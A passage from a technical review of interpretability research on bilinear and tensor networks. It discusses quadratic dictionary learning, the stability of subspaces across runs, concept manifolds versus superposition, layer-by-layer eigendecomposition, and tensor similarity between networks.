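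The 2025 paper includes a more informative comparison, in which one variant's reconstruction had to pass through 2,048 mixtures of the original 16,384 entries. This bottleneck lowered the error in all but the first layers, which suggests that some entries belong together. But the mixing could also have lowered the error by correcting for overlap, since a mirrored decoder counts the common part of two overlapping entries twice.

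An SAE's error on x must be converted to an error on xxᵀ before it can be compared with the errors of the bilinear dictionaries. If an SAE misses a small share s of the squared length of x, its error on xxᵀ is about 2s, so an error of 0.15 on x becomes about 0.29. After this correction, the bilinear dictionaries had lower errors than an SAE in most layers. But the SAE was trained to reconstruct x rather than xxᵀ, and it had only 32 active entries per token, while the bilinear dictionaries used thousands of small but nonzero strengths. The result shows that quadratic dictionaries capture products well, but not that they give a shorter description of the activations.

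Dooms and Gauderis also estimated how well a dictionary of a given size could do on random inputs. Their dictionaries beat this baseline with up to 64 entries per dimension. So the entries capture regularities in the activations, although ordinary one-dimensional features would produce regularities too.

### The examples and their selection

To look at a composite entry, Dooms and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of its matrix and plotted activations along the top three. They describe four patterns in layer 18 of Qwen 3.5:

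- **Cones:** the points extend along one or more lines, as for an entry that responds to specific years.
- **Clusters:** an entry for the United States has separate groups of points for the tokens in "U.S."
- **Interpolations:** occurrences of "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol.
- **Subsets:** an entry has opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place.

Another subset entry is positive for "for instance" and "for example" and negative for other uses of "for". The researchers hand-picked this entry, one for years and the one for the United States for their main figure. To counter selection bias, they also show the first six entries by index, after excluding two that were active on most inputs. Two of the six were mainly linear, and the other four formed clusters.

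The plots overrepresent unusual activations. The chance of including a token grows with roughly the fourth power of its distance from the centre, so a token twice as far out is about 16 times as likely to appear. This makes a faint shape visible, but also makes it look more common than it is. A language model wrote the short labels for the 20 most important entries, and nobody evaluated them.

For the 2025 paper, Dooms and Gauderis spent about an hour inspecting roughly 50 candidates and published the most interesting ones, including a circle, centred away from the origin, for the first digits of years. Most concepts looked linear, but about half of the candidates also showed some nonlinear structure. The paper also shows four unselected entries, one of which responded to "world", "global" and "international" in one direction and to "believe", "think" and "feel" in another. Dooms and Gauderis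 suggest that these two groups of words share a subspace without any deeper connection in meaning. If so, the entry is polysemantic. An entry with several dimensions can hold several features, and the method does not guarantee that they are related.

### One subspace, many dictionaries

The most important result for choosing a basis is that dictionaries can span similar subspaces even when their individual entries differ. Dooms and colleagues paired each entry in one dictionary with its counterpart in another and measured how well the pairs agreed. When the dictionaries differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, the pairs agreed by 15–50%, but the subspaces spanned by whole dictionaries agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. When the dictionaries used different priors, individual entries agreed even less, but the subspaces still agreed closely.

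This is a subspace of the lifted space. Its elements are quadratic forms, not directions in the activations. Two dictionaries can span the same subspace in the following way:

| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic dictionary | x₁² | x₂² |
| Composite dictionary | (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 | (x₁² − x₂²)/√2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the two diagonal entries of xxᵀ exactly and miss the off-diagonal entries, so they have the same error on every input. But the first appears to contain two directions, while the second appears to contain a circle and a hyperbola.

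The same thing happens in larger dictionaries. Rotating a set of entries among themselves never changes the decoder's total, so the reconstruction error is the same for every rotation, and only the prior and the sparsity penalty can favour one over another. If x₁ and x₂ represent features that rarely occur together, the penalty will favour the atomic dictionary, because usually no more than one of its entries is active.

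Without restrictions on its entries, the best dictionary spans the directions in the lifted space where the data is largest, as in principal component analysis. The data determines that subspace, so any well-trained dictionary should come close to it, which makes high agreement between subspaces less surprising. The agreement shows that training is reliable, but not that the subspace is made of concepts.

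Dictionaries from different runs do disagree on individual entries, but the disagreement is easy to overstate. In the 2025 paper, atomic dictionaries that differed only in their random starting points had an overall similarity above 99%, but the similarity between their individual entries was 0.5–0.6. Even a dictionary compared with itself scored only 0.65–0.8 on the entry measure, because overlap between entries lowers the score. The 2026 measure gives a dictionary a score of 1 with itself, so its result of 15–50% is clearer evidence of disagreement. These figures are averages, and they could hide a core of entries that every run finds.

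The 2026 formula for overall agreement also has a problem as printed, because it compares the tables K, which change when the entries are reordered. The 2025 formula avoids this by comparing the complete maps from xxᵀ to its reconstruction. This may be a notation error, but it makes the earlier result safer to rely on.

Dooms and Gauderis conclude that consistency of the whole matters more than consistency of the entries. They point out that people who work with linear models rarely insist on a particular basis, because their tools give the same answers in any basis. This is a good argument when the goal is to find a subspace to intervene on or to compare networks, as with the tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues.

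It helps less with naming features. If one run has an entry for "for instance" and another spreads the same information over five entries, the label belongs to a particular dictionary and may not describe a part of the model. Dooms and colleagues accept much of this, and argue that when reconstruction errors are similar, the choice between such dictionaries depends less on which is true than on which is easier to interpret. Testing whether an entry means one thing still takes other evidence, such as finding the same entry across runs and priors, or removing it from the model and seeing the expected effect.

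The result does not apply directly to the hidden units of a bilinear layer. A dictionary's entries can be rotated freely because the mirrored decoder undoes the rotation, but a layer's hidden units cannot. The layer's weights therefore contain information about its parts that reconstruction alone does not provide.

### Superposed directions or one shape

Quadratic dictionaries also raise the possibility that some apparent superposition comes from miscounting. A model might represent a concept as a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface, instead of a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can capture a manifold. A small group of entries can span the space that contains the whole manifold, or many entries can each cover a small region of the manifold.

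Suppose a model places the months of the year on a circle, and an SAE tiles the circle with 12 entries, 30 degrees apart. If the month is a single two-dimensional feature, it fits in the plane without superposition. An analyst who counted each entry as a feature would find 12 features in two dimensions and conclude that the plane has a lot of superposition. Neighbouring entries have a cosine of 0.87, which reflects how close January is to February but would be severe interference if the features were unrelated.

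Dooms and colleagues argue that quadratic dictionaries avoid this fragmentation, because a single composite entry of rank 2 can capture the plane of a circle. If a and b are the coordinates in the plane, this entry's value is a² + b², which is the same for every month and so doesn't identify the position within the plane. Reconstructing xxᵀ requires two more entries, a² − b² and 2ab, and even these have the same values for opposite months such as January and July. An analyst can recover the exact position by projecting the activation x onto the plane, which is a linear operation.

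The empirical case for composite dictionaries is that they have lower errors than atomic ones and that most of their entries need up to about five dimensions. Many entries are close to one-dimensional, but a long tail is more complicated. The plots also show clusters and curves that a list of single directions would not reveal.

The main objection is that the entries of a flexible dictionary take whatever shape its prior imposes. Dooms and colleagues make this criticism of earlier autoencoders, whose entries they say "mirror the imposed prior". Their own results are open to the same criticism. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5, composite entries had low rank, but most quadratic entries had full rank. Since both describe the same layer, the number of dimensions in an entry does not directly measure the number in a feature. They also note that low-rank structure emerges only when the prior requires it.

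The prior alone does not force most entries down to five dimensions, since a composite entry has about 16 components on average. But low rank does not distinguish a multi-dimensional feature from several features in superposition. For example, three unrelated features could lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart and never active together. The entry a² + b² responds equally to all three. Its matrix has rank 2, as it would for the circle of months, although each of the three features is one-dimensional.

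A plot can distinguish these cases, because the months form a ring and the three features form three spokes. The hand-picked entry for years is evidence for superposition by this test, since Dooms and colleagues describe it as several overlapping linear subspaces. They also report that cone-shaped entries often contain several directions that are not perpendicular. The plotted eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so they can mix these directions, as they do in an interaction matrix.

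Multi-dimensional features plausibly account for some apparent superposition, but nobody has established how much. A useful control would be to generate artificial activations from one-dimensional features in superposition, train a composite dictionary on them, and count how many entries look multi-dimensional. This would give a false-positive rate for the language-model results. Interventions would also help, but Dooms and colleagues leave them to future work.

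*Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes PolySAE, which keeps the linear encoder of an SAE but adds quadratic and cubic terms to the decoder. Two dictionary entries that are active together can then contribute something that neither contributes alone. A standard SAE cannot separate a compound concept from the mere co-occurrence of its parts. If "French" and "dog" are entries, for example, PolySAE could represent a special meaning of their combination without a third entry. The extra terms increase the parameter count by about 3% for GPT-2 small. Like bilinear autoencoders, PolySAE describes activations, so it bears only indirectly on the weights of a bilinear layer.

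### From activations to the bilinear tensor

A quadratic dictionary could nevertheless simplify the analysis of a bilinear layer that reads the same activations. If the dictionary reconstructs xxᵀ well, then

xᵀQx ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ⟨Q, Aᵢ⟩,

where ⟨Q, Aᵢ⟩ is the dot product of the two matrices. The output is now a plain weighted sum of the entries' strengths, with no interactions between entries. A dictionary of 8,192 entries has 8,192 coefficients for each output, while an SAE of the same size has about 33.6 million interaction coefficients.

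Dooms and Gauderis reached an error of 0.14 in their longest run, on 256 million tokens. At that error, the part of xxᵀ that the dictionary missed has 37% of the length of xxᵀ, and the layer might depend heavily on that part. They list a related project, linking the dictionaries of successive layers, as future work.

Pearce and colleagues proposed a more direct approach, applying sparse dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor itself. This would mean finding a shared list of directions wⱼ, which need not be perpendicular, and writing each output's interaction matrix as a sum of a few terms cⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this, and the eigendecomposition by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg remains the nearest attempt.

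There is a good reason to try it. Suppose again that f₁ and f₂ overlap, that they contribute equally to one output, and that f₂ contributes half as much as f₁ to another. The interaction matrices are

Q₁ = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ and Q₂ = f₁f₁ᵀ + ½f₂f₂ᵀ.

The eigenvectors of each matrix mix the two features, but 2Q₂ − Q₁ equals f₁f₁ᵀ and 2(Q₁ − Q₂) equals f₂f₂ᵀ. We can therefore recover features exactly from two outputs that use them in different proportions, even though neither output is enough alone. A shared dictionary could use such differences across hundreds of outputs.

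A learned dictionary would face two difficulties. First, as Riggs notes in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, the usual form of a bilinear layer is already a decomposition of its tensor. For almost all weights of the sizes considered earlier, it is the only exact decomposition with so few terms, so a sparser dictionary would need more terms or be inexact. Second, sparsity depends on which outputs the analyst counts. If features use separate terms, an output direction that mixes ten features needs at least ten times as many terms as one that isolates a single feature.

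Parameter decomposition is a related approach that looks for simple components that add up to a network's weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that singular value decomposition cannot identify mechanisms in superposition, and introduces a method that does not require orthogonal components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces the amount of computation by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices. No published work appears to apply either method to a bilinear tensor.

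The second method would split a bilinear layer's W and V into components separately. A component of W with read-out sᵀx and a component of V with read-out tᵀx together contribute (sᵀx)(tᵀx) times a fixed output vector, and the layer's output is the sum over all such pairs. With 3,000 components in each matrix, there would be 9 million pairs, but if only 30 of each were needed on a given input, 900 pairs would be enough to explain the output. The components could overlap, and each pair would be an explicit computation. As with an SAE, though, the components would depend on the inputs used to find them.

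## Attempts to reverse-engineer whole bilinear networks

A complete account of one bilinear layer would explain only one step of a deep network. A stack of bilinear layers computes a polynomial, so an analyst could in principle write a single exact formula for the network's outputs in terms of its inputs. But after two or three layers, that formula is far too long to read.

### How terms multiply with depth

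A bilinear layer multiplies two linear read-outs, so each term of its output is a product of two inputs. The next layer multiplies two such outputs, which gives products of four inputs. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues point out in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) that L layers reach degree 2ᴸ. Appending a constant 1 to the input also allows terms of lower degree.

The table shows the number of distinct products for one output of a network with 512 inputs. The last column includes only products among 30 active features.

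| Layers | Degree | Products of inputs | Products of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,328 | 465 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 billion | 40,920 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 38.6 million |

The number of weights grows much more slowly, by about 3.1 million per layer if each layer has 2,048 hidden units. The coefficients in the formula are therefore far from independent, and the weights describe the same function much more compactly.

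Sharkey's argument from pairwise interactions still holds for each layer separately. But across three layers, up to eight input features can have a joint effect, so an analyst can't just study each pair and add up the results. Attention allows even more features to interact. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give the degree of one bilinear attention layer as 5, so two stacked layers can reach degree 25.

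Interference also compounds across layers. If each layer squares its input, a read-out that is 10% too large becomes 21% too large after one layer, 46% after two and 114% after three. Residual connections limit this growth because part of the signal bypasses each layer.

### Decomposing one layer at a time

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg extended eigendecomposition to deep networks that contain only bilinear layers, working backwards from the output:

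1. Choose an output direction, such as the score for the digit 6, and compute the eigenvectors of the last layer's interaction matrix.
2. Treat each eigenvector as an output direction of the layer below, and compute the eigenvectors of its interaction matrix.
3. Repeat this down to the first layer, then use the embedding weights to turn the final eigenvectors into patterns in the input.

The result is a tree that reproduces the network exactly. Two input patterns interact only where their branches join. But each eigenvector has as many branches as the layer below has dimensions. In a network with 300 dimensions, one digit has 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, 90,000 in the layer below and 27 million in the one below that.

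An example shows how mixing passes down the tree. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₃x₄, and the second computes y = h₁h₂. The four inputs are unrelated features, each with its own axis, so no space in this network holds more features than dimensions. The output is an AND of all four inputs.

The second layer computes a product, so its eigenvectors are a sum and a difference:

y = ½s² − ½t², where s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and t = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

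As with any product of two features, neither term alone is the AND.

The procedure now uses s as the output direction for the first layer. In that direction, the layer computes (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)/√2, which involves all four inputs and has eigenvalues of 0.35, 0.35, −0.35 and −0.35. If the procedure had used h₁ instead, the layer's eigenvectors would have involved only x₁ and x₂.

These tied eigenvalues create further mixing. The directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are valid eigenvectors for the two positive eigenvalues, but so are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). A tiny stray interaction between x₁ and x₃ would make software return approximately the second pair. The direction t adds four more eigenvectors with the same ambiguity. The tree therefore uses eight squared read-outs to describe one product of four features, and each read-out may respond to all four.

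An analyst can prune the tree by following only the largest eigenvalues. In Pearce, Dooms and Rigg's two-layer digit classifier, each digit typically had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. Following these two branches produced the sharp and vague patterns for the digit 6 described earlier.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did not expect the full tree to be useful for very large models or realistic models with attention. They saw it mainly as a tool for studying how small networks build features. In *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024), a web summary of the work, they also called the approach feasible only for shallow models.

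### One set of directions for each layer

The tree is so large because it computes new eigenvectors for every path. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues avoid this by finding a single set of directions at each interface between layers. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. **Orthogonalisation.** Starting at the input, rewrite each layer so that its outputs correspond to perpendicular patterns of length 1, and move whatever is left over into the next layer.
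2. **Diagonalisation.** Starting at the output, compute a matrix for each interface that measures how much each direction contributes to the whole network's tensor. Use its eigenvectors as the new coordinates.
3. **Truncation.** Remove the directions that contribute least.

The first two steps do not change what the network computes, and no step writes out the full tensor. Running time grows linearly with the number of layers and with the fourth power of their width. Memory grows with the cube of the width, which Dooms and colleagues expect to be the main obstacle for wide models.

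The orthogonalisation step also solves a problem with analysing middle layers. As with word embeddings, an invertible change of coordinates between two layers leaves the network's function unchanged but alters the second layer's eigenvectors. Orthogonalisation removes this freedom, so the final directions don't depend on the coordinates that training produced, apart from signs and ties.

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on a classifier for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The classifier had three bilinear layers with 256 dimensions and an accuracy of about 85%. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Decomposing each layer separately did not reveal that so many dimensions were unneeded. The four interfaces had 83 to 229 effective dimensions when layers were decomposed separately, but only 2 to 13 when the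 algorithm considered the whole network, as measured by how evenly the singular values were spread.

The first two layers were almost linear. About 90% of the size of their interaction matrices came from products with the constant input, which are weighted sums. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear, and the leading eigenvectors looked like typical digits.

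This is the most complete published account of a multilayer bilinear network, but the network was an easy case. Its formula could have had degree 8, yet most of the multiplication happened in one layer. Similar networks reached 83.8% with one layer and 85.4% with three, so the additional layers contributed little. Without the constant, each interface had about 14 effective dimensions out of 256, which leaves plenty of room for features without superposition.

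The algorithm produces candidate features, but they must be perpendicular at each interface, so it cannot give every feature its own direction if there are more than 256 features. The problems with overlaps and ties also remain. The algorithm ranks directions by their contribution to the weights, not by how often they occur in the data. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with complex interactions across layers to be harder to interpret.

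### Comparing whole networks

The tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also avoids writing out the full tensor. Starting at the input, the calculation builds a small table of dot products between the two networks' hidden directions and updates it at each layer. For a bilinear layer, an update takes a few matrix multiplications. The final table gives the similarity between the two networks' full tensors.

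In one experiment, researchers trained a single bilinear layer to add numbers modulo 113 and used tensor similarity to compare its weights throughout training. The network first memorised the training examples, then abruptly began to answer new ones correctly. The similarity scores showed that its weights continued to reorganise after that jump. Earlier research had already worked out the algorithm that networks learn for this task, so the researchers did not need to recover it from the scores.

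The largest test used a language model with two bilinear attention layers, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity distinguished stages of training that other measures did not clearly separate. But the scores do not show what the model learned at each stage. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to particular components.

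In a network with several layers, the method symmetrises each layer separately, because symmetrising the whole tensor would take too much computation. Two networks can therefore compute the same function without scoring 1, although a score of 1 still implies that they compute the same function.

For example, one two-layer network might compute (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). Both output the product of all four inputs, but the published recursion for bilinear layers gives them a similarity of 0 because their first layers compute different products. The similarity therefore depends on the networks' intermediate steps as well as the functions they compute. This matters less for successive checkpoints of one network than for networks trained separately, and it may even help someone who wants to compare those steps.

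A perfect score would also not make an explanation understandable. The full eigenvector tree reproduces a network exactly, but it has millions of branches, too many for anyone to read. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates faithfulness from understandability. Faithful explanations of the components combine into a faithful explanation of the whole, but an explanation's complexity depends on who is interpreting it and has no universal measure.

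### What researchers report

Logan Riggs, a co-author of the tensor similarity work, has struggled to reverse-engineer a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small. In 2026 he wrote that he was also finding one language task and some toy algorithmic tasks very difficult to reverse-engineer, despite the architecture's advantages. He thinks researchers who fail on this easier case are fundamentally confused, but that the object they are confused about is at least easy to analyse.

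This is one researcher's testimony, not an experiment. Riggs did not describe the tasks in detail, state what would count as success or compare his progress with an attempt on ordinary networks. His report of difficulty is credible partly because he has reason to hope the work is easy. On Manifund, a funding platform, he calls tensor transformers one of the most underrated research directions and says he worked on the first SAE paper in 2023. His claim that tensor transformers are easier has weaker support because it rests on the algebra and his own judgement.

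The difficulty may also reflect how few people have tried. Riggs guessed that only four or five researchers were working full time on interpreting tensor networks. He expected the obvious approach of expanding a model into its polynomial terms to fail because the number of terms grows exponentially.

Small ordinary networks have also been hard to reverse-engineer. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, found digit classifiers with one hidden layer harder to understand than they had expected and moved on to language models. They thought superposition might be the cause, but acknowledged that small networks might be difficult for other reasons. Bilinear digit classifiers have readable eigenvectors, which is some evidence that removing the activation function helps, though nobody has fully reverse-engineered those classifiers either.

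### Superposition, depth or a missing basis

Superposition, depth and the lack of a suitable basis could each explain why whole networks remain hard to interpret, and each would call for a different remedy. Superposition would leave unwanted interactions even after an analyst had found the right features. Depth would make long chains of computation hard to follow even if every layer were clear. A missing basis would make a simple computation look complicated until someone found the right directions.

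The four-input example shows that a missing basis is enough to make the layer-by-layer method produce mixed directions, even in a two-layer network without superposition. The original hidden units describe the same network with three products. Individual entries in the quadratic dictionaries of Dooms and colleagues are unstable, which suggests that the same problem occurs in real activations, although those activations came from ordinary language models.

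Sparse training provides indirect support. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) trains transformers with most of their weights set to zero and explains their circuits down to individual neurons and attention channels. When most connections are absent, the network's own units are more likely to be a useful basis. But sparse weights also simplify the paths between layers, so the result doesn't show that the basis is what made the circuits interpretable. Training bilinear networks with sparse weights would show whether the two approaches work better together.

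A more direct test would use artificial tasks with known features and change one factor at a time:

| Change | Result that would point to superposition | Result that would point to depth | Result that would point to a missing basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the layers but keep the same features | The network becomes much easier to interpret | Little changes | Little changes |
| Train deeper networks on a task that one layer can solve | Little changes | The network becomes much harder to interpret | Little changes |
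| Give the analyst the true feature directions at every layer | Many unwanted coefficients remain | Each layer becomes clear, but the whole network does not | Most of the difficulty disappears |

The depth test needs a task that one bilinear layer can solve. An AND of eight on-or-off inputs is unsuitable because it requires degree 8 and therefore at least three bilinear layers. Comparing a deeper network on that task with a single layer on an AND of two inputs would change the difficulty of the task as well as the depth. The researchers would also have to check that the deeper networks use their additional layers, since the SVHN classifier mostly did not.

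No published study appears to have run these comparisons on bilinear networks. For now, a missing basis is the best-supported explanation for trouble in small networks, where features need not be crowded and there are few layers to follow. Riggs's difficulty with toy tasks fits this explanation, but we cannot rule out the others without knowing the size and depth of his networks. All three problems probably occur together in a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, because it has to represent many rare features and its degree grows with every layer.
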